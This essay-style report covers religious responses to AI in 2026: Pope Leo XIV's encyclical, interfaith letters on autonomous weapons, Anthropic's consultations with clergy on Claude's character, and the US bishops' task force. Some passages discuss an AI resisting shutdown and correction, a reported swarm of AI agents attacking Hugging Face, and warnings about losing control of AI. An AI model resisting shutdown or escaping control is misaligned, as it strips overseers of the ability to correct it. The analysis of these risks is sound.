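Andreessen is right that people would die because of a delay, and those who want a slower pace should say so. But suppose that faster progress in AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that a one-year delay would reduce the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by one in a thousand. The delay would lose a million lives and save eight million on average. In this example, a delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than one in 8,000.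 Nobody knows the real numbers. Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that the danger is negligible, or that a delay would do almost nothing to reduce it.

The calculation also leaves out whether someone imposed the danger, which matters to Leo. It counts patients who die waiting for a cure the same as people killed by an escaped AI system, but a company that released the system would have imposed the danger on those victims. Someone who thinks people have dignity, and not only well-being to add up, will want stronger reasons for imposing a danger than for failing to provide a benefit.

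Peter Thiel's hostility has a different basis. By October 2026 he was accusing Leo of exploiting AI's unpopularity, and a pope who asks for global rules looks much like the danger Thiel describes in his Antichrist lectures. Both men worry about a small group imposing its will on everyone else, though Leo sees that group in the AI companies and Thiel expects it to be the regulators. Paragraph 107 applies to both groups, because if it is wrong for a few engineers to decide the morality of AI, it would also be wrong for a few officials.

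### What the Vatican did next

*Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026) reports that on 16 May, the day after he signed the encyclical, Leo set up a commission on AI made up of seven Vatican institutions that take turns coordinating it. It also says the encyclical made the Church the first major institution to offer ethical guidance for the age of AI. That is an exaggeration, because the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The commission may prove more important than who was first, because a permanent body could question experts for the Vatican, as the American bishops' committee did before 1983, if it invites sceptics as well as people already worried.

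In July, Nobel laureates and AI researchers met in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, and signed a declaration. The subject was a natural one for the Vatican because Catholic teaching already condemned the destruction of whole cities, and people can worry about a faulty warning system without believing in superintelligence. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

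That agreement addresses only part of the danger, since a president who keeps the power to launch may still rely on software that reports an attack. A human decision protects people only if the person making it has the time and information to refuse. Any rule about AI and nuclear weapons would therefore have to cover the systems that detect and assess an attack, as well as the order to fire.

Leo renewed his warnings about AI at a Vatican meeting on 24 September, and The News International reported that he was expected to do so again the next day at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. On his flight home from France on 28 September, a journalist asked him whether he feared that AI might cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Leo answered that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep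 over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026) led with the first half of this answer. The Associated Press led with the second half, because President Trump had called the idea of AI going rogue a "hoax" and Leo had said that the concerns were not "fake news".

The two halves are consistent, just as a homeowner can sleep soundly and still install a smoke alarm. But Leo went further than he needed to when he denied that people had raised these concerns for financial or other benefit. Some of them may have, and a pope has no special way to know. He could more easily have defended the claim that a warning can be true even when the person giving it profits.

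He advised bringing political leaders, AI companies and social organisations together to discuss what is already happening and what might follow. Winfield reports that he also mentioned the day's news that the chip-maker Nvidia was introducing guardrails for AI, and noted that the company had earlier resisted outside regulation. Unless the law requires such guardrails, a company can drop them whenever they become expensive.

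### The danger Leo did not name

Leo appears not to have named AGI or catastrophic risk in the encyclical, though he had certainly heard of the subject. *Antiqua et nova* had discussed AGI and existential risk only 16 months earlier, and the scientists who met at the Vatican in September 2025 had appealed to him about superintelligence.

Leo may have wanted to concentrate on harms that people already suffer and on who holds power. Paragraph 107 fits this explanation, because a few people can impose their morality through today's chatbots. The anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, a letter about workers who were already poor, fits it too. Because he writes to more than a billion Catholics, Leo also has a pastoral reason to start with problems they can see, such as a lost job or a child who confides in a chatbot.

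Leo may also have avoided claims that could soon look out of date. Catholics still read *Rerum novarum* after 135 years, whereas experts define AGI in several ways and revised their forecasts of machine abilities by more than a decade between 2022 and 2023. This explains why he left out the terms better than why he left out the danger, since he could have written about machines escaping human control without using any fashionable word or giving a date. He also risked a technical claim in paragraph 98 that will become outdated if researchers like Olah work out how AI models think.

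Leo may instead believe that the danger lies in people rather than machines, but this explanation fits only some of the evidence. In its favor, *Antiqua et nova* put misuse ahead of the more distant risks, and the language of disarming suits a danger that comes from human rivalry. Paragraph 98 counts against it, because if even the makers of AI do not understand what they have cultivated, good intentions are not enough to make it safe. So does his answer on the plane, when he was asked directly about the end of humanity and warned against closing our eyes to it. He may have changed his mind during the summer, since by then several AI researchers had spoken publicly about extinction.

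The first explanation seems the most likely, though the second may also be partly true. Leo's September remarks are the clearest sign that he takes catastrophic risk seriously, but an answer to a journalist has far less authority than an encyclical. Because of the omission, a Catholic who wants to ban superintelligence cannot say that *Magnifica humanitas* requires it, but she can argue from paragraph 98 and the duty to protect human life that nobody may release a powerful system that its own makers do not understand. Other Catholics remain free to dispute her account of the facts.

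## Clergy, AI companies and congregations in 2026

Religious groups were discussing the risks of AI before Leo's encyclical. On 25 February 2026 the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of 356 Protestant, Orthodox, Anglican and other churches, held an online panel on the risks of AGI, which the encyclical does not name. More than 200 people attended, according to the council's *Panel discussion focuses on risks of AI* (2026), a small audience for churches with over 580 million members. The council ran the panel as part of its own series on AI, and its release mentions no outside sponsor or joint demand.

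Tegmark, one of the speakers, said that asking whether people are for or against technology is like asking whether they are for or against fire, which can cook a meal or burn down a neighbour's house. Both examples depend on who lights the fire, but what he fears from AGI is closer to a fire that escapes from a careful person. Antje Jackelén, a former archbishop of the Church of Sweden, thought theologians should in principle welcome technology that relieves suffering, and then ask who benefits from it in the short and long run. Kenneth Mtata, a programme director at the council, recalled that church leaders meeting in Stockholm in 1925 had already worried about what machines were doing to work and cities.

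### A letter, a covenant and two programmes for clergy

On 17 April, 20 people wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees about AI weapons. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter and is its only visible sponsor. It had also published the letter on state AI laws the previous November. The signatories called themselves "shepherds of our communities", but only six rabbis and a Catholic monsignor used a clerical title. The others included five people from organisations with Latter-day Saint roots, two from a Buddhist initiative on AI, several academics, and Brian Boyd, who works with American religious groups for the Future of Life Institute. Nobody signed on behalf of a denomination, or of a Muslim or Hindu body.

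The signatories asked for a law requiring a "human in the loop". Before the armed forces could strike a target recommended by an AI system, a person would have to review the target, confirm that striking it complied with the rules of war and authorise the strike. They allowed for exceptions such as missile defence, where delay is dangerous. They argued that today's systems perform poorly in unfamiliar circumstances and that machines cannot grasp the gravity of ending a life. Better engineering might fix only the first problem. They also pointed out that the Pentagon's existing policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

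The Faith-AI Covenant began on 30 April with a closed meeting in New York. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies met with Sikhs, Baha'is, Latter-day Saints, the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese, the New York Board of Rabbis and the Hindu Temple Society of North America, among others. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* also lists a mosque, a Buddhist group and the World Council of Churches. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised the meeting in partnership with Precognition, the technology firm of Joanna Shields, who has worked for Google and Facebook and in British politics.

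News reports on the meeting name no funder. The alliance started in Abu Dhabi in 2018 as a group to protect children online, according to Church Times' *United Arab Emirates hosts new interfaith group* (2018). It plans to hold the covenant's final summit in Abu Dhabi. These links do not show that the Emirati government pays for the covenant, but such funding would matter because the Emirates has invested heavily in AI companies.

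Shields wants the meetings to produce a covenant, a set of principles that the companies will keep. "Regulation can't keep up with this," she said in CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). But the covenant will have no legal authority, according to *Plans for global roundtables focus on moral boundaries of AI*, so a company could sign it and later ignore it. If AI moves faster than legislators, that is a reason to write laws early rather than make the rules voluntary. The meeting also followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule makes conversation franker, but it also prevents outsiders from holding a company to what its representative said.

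In October 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, and AI and Faith, which advises technology companies on ethics, announced a programme to train pastors, imams and religious teachers. The Future of Life Institute funded it. For the pilot year, the Institute for Security and Technology chose non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. It promised lessons on how AI works and on AI safety, with discussion guides and short videos, and planned a "civic engagement hub" to tell congregations when they could comment on government proposals.

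Many clergy want to speak about AI but have no suitable material, so the announcement meets a real need. It also gives the funder some influence over what congregations hear before they comment. A fair test would be whether the lessons include a competent expert who thinks the danger is small, and whether a mosque could use the hub to campaign on a subject the Future of Life Institute does not care about.

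The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, has asked pastors to join a coalition it convened, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*. A draft of the coalition's web page announces a first online gathering on 23 June and offers a handbook with ideas for sermons and an eight-week course for small groups. The draft does not name the coalition's funders. Joining requires no donation, political endorsement or public statement, and a pastor may sign privately and only receive a newsletter. A long list of names would therefore reveal little about how many pastors are willing to act.

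The alliance tells pastors that they have "the watchman's duty" and need not be technologists. The phrase refers to Ezekiel 33, in which a watchman blows his trumpet when he sees the sword coming. Some pastors joined without knowing what a language model was, so they had not yet seen any danger themselves and were passing on someone else's warning. That can still be right, but it makes them responsible for choosing carefully whose warning they pass on.

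These efforts share several people and organisations. The Future of Life Institute provided a speaker for the panel and a signatory for the letter, and it funded the training. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, spoke on the panel, advised Anthropic and belongs to a Vatican working group on AI. The Buddhist initiative signed the letter and attended the New York meeting. This overlap is not improper, since few people know both fields well, but it means the five initiatives are not five independent judgements that AI is dangerous.

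Not all religious activity concerned catastrophe. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) lists Seventh-day Adventist principles for using AI and a Christian benchmark from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network. Later in the year, a summit in Athens reaffirmed the joint statement that Jewish and Christian leaders had signed in Rome. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens summit moves AI ethics from principles to action* describes that statement as centred on accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good, a list that does not include the "red line" against superintelligence.

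### What Anthropic wanted from religious thinkers

On 30 and 31 March, Anthropic hosted 15 Christian scholars and clergy for a private dinner and for sessions with staff at its San Francisco headquarters. It wanted advice on the moral character of its AI model, Claude, and on the 29,000-word "constitution" describing how Claude should think and behave. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Green said that Anthropic cannot write a rule for every case, so it is trying to give Claude a disposition to behave well. Religions have tried to form people's characters for thousands of years, and he thought some of that experience might transfer.

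Religious guidance will not transfer easily to an AI model. Greg Cootsona, who directs AI and Faith, describes one difficulty in the group's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. Anthropic's staff asked how Claude should answer a user in despair. At another meeting, a Catholic had suggested reminding such people that they are children of God and can repent and begin again. A Buddhist thinker had said that the problem is attachment, and that people have no soul. Somebody proposed training Claude to combine the two answers, and Cootsona wondered how. Claude could fit its answer to each user's religion, but then the moral guidance would come from the user's tradition and owe little to Claude's own character.

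The topic most relevant to catastrophic risk was shutdown. One participant said that the group had discussed what attitude Claude should take to being switched off (Beliefnet, 2026, republishing a Washington Post report). A model that treated shutdown as something to avoid would have a reason to resist correction. Religious traditions contain many teachings about facing death calmly, and a company might well train a model on them. However, a model that writes calmly about being switched off may still resist when a task depends on staying on, and only tests of its behaviour can show whether it does.

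The same participant said some staff did not want to rule out that they were making a creature they owed a moral duty to, while others found this unhelpful. The group also discussed whether Claude could be a "child of God", though Green said machine sentience was not a main topic. Belief in such a duty would complicate shutting down a dangerous system in the same way as Kalman's view of machines.

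Anthropic then broadened its consultations with a meeting in late April that included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Latter-day Saint and Greek Orthodox participants. By 19 May it had consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes one experiment that came out of these talks. Participants in one session had repeatedly discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong, so the researchers gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before a consequential action. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, they saw "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests.

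This is the best evidence that the consultations affected anything technical, but it is limited. Anthropic gave no figures and said it did not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause. Researchers could separate the two by comparing the tool with one that makes the model pause but returns an unrelated message. The idea also came from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, so the result is weak evidence of what clergy in particular contributed. Anthropic did not report adding the tool to the Claude that customers use.

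### Moral cover, or a hearing?

Critics think the companies gain more from these meetings than the public does. Rumman Chowdhury, the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told the Associated Press, in the report that CP24 republished, that the outreach was "at best" a distraction. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that the conversation assumes companies will build these systems, when people should ask whether they want them at all. Chaudhary had made the same complaint to the Future of Life Institute from a Muslim point of view. This objection applies particularly well to discussions of Claude's character, because a guest who helps improve that character has in practice accepted that Claude will exist.

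Anthropic also needed support in the spring of 2026. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Trump administration had responded by blocking government departments and contractors from using its technology. Green said some of the Christians at first wondered whether the company was looking for political allies. All four participants who spoke to the Post came away thinking that the staff sincerely wanted help, and Green argued that religious thinkers would quickly have noticed insincerity.

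Their impression deserves some weight because they were in the room, though people who accepted the company's invitation were probably not its harshest critics. More importantly, sincerity would not settle the objection, because a company can listen sincerely, change nothing, and still look more trustworthy for having listened. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz therefore prefers to judge such companies by what they do and what their business rewards, rather than by their intentions. Boyd, who works for a group that campaigns against the race to AGI, saw both "some aspect of PR" and earnest questioning among some company staff.

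The case for taking part is that outsiders can question people who make important decisions, and hear things the public does not. Cootsona heard staff admit that they could not answer the big questions themselves. But he also concluded that decisions about AI are not made in any single place, and that even if Anthropic followed all of his organisation's advice, the result would be uncertain. Green recalled people asking what they were supposed to do with what they had discussed.

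Advisers could improve their position by asking the company to agree to publish their advice and its reply, to report which suggestions it tested, and to let them criticise it by name. These conditions would let outsiders see whether the advice had any effect, though they would not give advisers a veto over a release. Publishing the exchange would also help with another of Véliz's worries, that religious language gives company leaders more power to inspire obedience, because people who can read an argument rely less on the religious language around it.

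### September's warnings reach the churches

In July a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. In September, after the resignation and the warnings at Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Evangelicals Now summarised for British Christians. Amodei discussed biological weapons and cyberattacks but worried most about losing control of AI. He warned that within a year a swarm more capable than July's but no better aligned could hypothetically take over the whole internet and cause a financial catastrophe. In Britain, 70 MPs and peers called on the prime minister to adopt a bill on superintelligence and work for an international ban.

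The British scientists whom the newspaper consulted were mostly sceptical of talk about extinction, but Catholic experts in America were more receptive. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whom Gina Christian (2026) interviewed along with Green in *Experts*, described the calls for a slowdown as "reasonable" and "overdue". Sanders runs the company behind Magisterium AI, which answers questions using Catholic teaching, so he might be expected to play down AI's dangers. Green said that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, and that others should respect their judgement. His argument holds for AI's capabilities but is weaker for the remedy, because familiarity with the technology is not enough to judge whether China would keep to a slowdown or who should enforce one.

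Russell Moore, who had lost sleep over AI in 2019, wrote about the people warning of its dangers. His column for Christianity Today was titled *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026). Disliking or admiring the people who give a warning is not evidence about whether it is true.

The Catholic bishops of the United States produced the most concrete results that month. On 16 September the committee that acts as their board of directors met technology companies and AI specialists. Afterwards it created a task force under Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley, and more than a dozen bishops went to Capitol Hill to ask for safety rules and for laws to protect children online. The USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these steps as a response to Leo's encyclical and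 adds that "recent events" had made action more urgent. The meeting with the companies was presumably scheduled before Amodei's essay appeared, so the warnings probably added urgency to the bishops' plans more than they caused them.

Cantú told Gina Christian (2026), in *‘We all have a voice’ on AI*, that he wants parents, teachers and workers to put "the appropriate amount of pressure" on companies and politicians. He believes that technology companies come to the Church because it is global and has no financial or political motive in this matter. "We have nothing to gain from AI," he said. That is too strong, because Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven American patients each day and may save money with AI, and the bishops' conference invests in companies. The Church can also gain attention and influence from a subject that worries many people. It is still worth hearing because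 its interests are smaller than Anthropic's and point in several directions.

Cantú admitted that he had learned everything he knew about AI in the previous five months. When the bishops met in Baltimore in November, their priorities looked broader than the September alarm. Crux's *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026) reports that the task force would lobby for "clear guardrails", monitor the effect on jobs, speak up for workers and collect good practice for the young. One of its three academic consultants, the bioethicist Charles Camosy, said he mostly brought concerns about health care. Archbishop Paul Coakley, the conference's president, called AI a faint reflection of human intelligence and said "it's ours to guide and correct". This is sound Catholic teaching about responsibility, but it also assumes that people will still be able to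 correct AI, which Amodei had just put in doubt.

At Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, Pastor Joseph Hutchinson began a sermon with the Book of Revelation and told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". Higgins (2026) reports in *AI Has a God Problem* that members' questions prompted the sermon. In about 50 years of preaching, Hutchinson had never heard people so anxious, even about wars or the economy. He thought that the more people predict doom, the more others conclude that the preacher and the Bible were right.

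A preacher can easily connect AI with passages in Revelation such as chapter 13, where a beast gives breath to an image so that it can speak, and has everyone who will not worship the image killed. But Hutchinson's remark treats the scientists' warnings as support for the prophecy, and a listener who already trusts the prophecy may then treat it as support for the warnings, although this adds no independent evidence for either. The claim that AI "wants" to be God also moves attention from the companies, which a congregation could influence, to a motive that no researcher has shown AI to have.

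Such a sermon could lead people to act or to wait. The survey by Billet and colleagues suggests that their response depends largely on whether they think humans can influence how the world ends. A congregation that hears about Revelation may therefore also need to hear whether people can do anything about AI.

### What believers fear

One pastor's impression of 150 people cannot show what American Christians think, and the polls closest to this subject don't show it either. Billet and colleagues compared religious groups' views on the end of the world but did not ask about AI in particular. Other pollsters who asked about AI reported on Americans in general.

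In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 73 per cent thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe could still want to keep it out of religion, so the second question does not measure how many people expect a catastrophe.

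The April letter on weapons also came with a poll. Rocco reports in *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* that 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement instead of being left entirely to AI, and that 76 per cent worried about government surveillance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on these subjects, released the poll. The question about weapons is also easy to agree with. A harder question would have been whether people still wanted human approval of every strike if it made their own army slower than an enemy's.

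The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll on superintelligence deals more directly with catastrophic risk, but the published total does not show whether evangelicals, Muslims and atheists answered differently.

A useful survey of believers would ask separately about losing a job, children who confide in chatbots, false religious teaching, and a disaster that killed a large part of humanity. If a pollster asks only whether people are "concerned about AI", a mother worried about her son's chatbot and an engineer worried about extinction will both say yes, and a campaigner can count both as supporters. The bishops' programme for November suggests that the distinction matters, since nearly everything specific in it concerned work, children and health.

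A single survey, even a good one, could not show that religion caused the answers. If white evangelicals turned out to be more afraid of AI than people with no religion, the difference might be explained by age, region or party, since white evangelicals are older on average and more often Southern and Republican. The survey also could not show whether sermons had made people anxious or anxious people had asked for sermons, as Hutchinson's congregation did. Researchers would have to interview the same people before and after they heard a religious message, as some did with *Laudato si'* in 2015, when they found very little change.

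### Looking for an effect on decisions

*Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption* (MacKenzie) reports that the Word & Wisdom coalition led a November 2025 letter with 43 signatories against overriding state AI laws. Congress left the override out of the defence bill, but there is no evidence that the faith leaders changed the result. The Senate had already voted down a similar measure, and state officials from both parties opposed this one. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws anyway.

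The letter on weapons is a better test because its signatories made a precise request. On 10 June, less than two months later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces the wording to a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with parts of another Democratic bill. Reed was one of the four people the faith leaders had written to. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the faith leaders had called ill-defined, but it spells out what the phrase requires, including a way for operators to intervene and records of how a system chose its targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and does not require a person to approve each strike.

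Liang attributes the senators' interest to unease about the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon policy. In January the defence secretary told the department to require companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models, and the quarrel with Anthropic followed. In early June national security and AI specialists, including Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, also asked for safeguards on AI weapons. They cited Vice President J. D. Vance in support, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*. The faith leaders may have helped, but their influence is impossible to measure because so many others were pressing for similar safeguards.

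A bill that three members of the House introduced on 17 July comes closer to what the letter asked for. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI weapon, and for five years commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. It exempts missile defence, as the faith leaders had suggested. But the word "or" might allow an officer to supervise a system without approving each target, which is less than they wanted. One sponsor, Don Beyer, was interested in the subject before the letter and had been working since 2023 to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons.

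Dates can at least rule out some influences. The Senate committee approved a draft that would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Nobel laureates who met in the papal gardens signed their declaration on AI and nuclear weapons five weeks later, so the declaration cannot have produced that text. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms before its March summit with Christian leaders, so the summit did not cause the refusal. Earlier conversations might have strengthened the company's resolve, since it had consulted religious thinkers while writing Claude's constitution.

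Higgins describes opposition from the pulpit as a new political risk for the AI industry. This is a forecast about what voters may do, and confirming it would require a survey of churchgoers' reasons for voting.

Religious concern has clearly changed one kind of decision, how churches use their own money. In November the American bishops voted to update their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions also use. Their conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". To apply this rule, someone will have to decide whether a company fails if it replaces workers, if its chatbot harms a child, or if it releases a powerful system that its own engineers do not understand. The bishops would then be judging individual companies on specific evidence, and a company that lost Catholic investors would know the reason.
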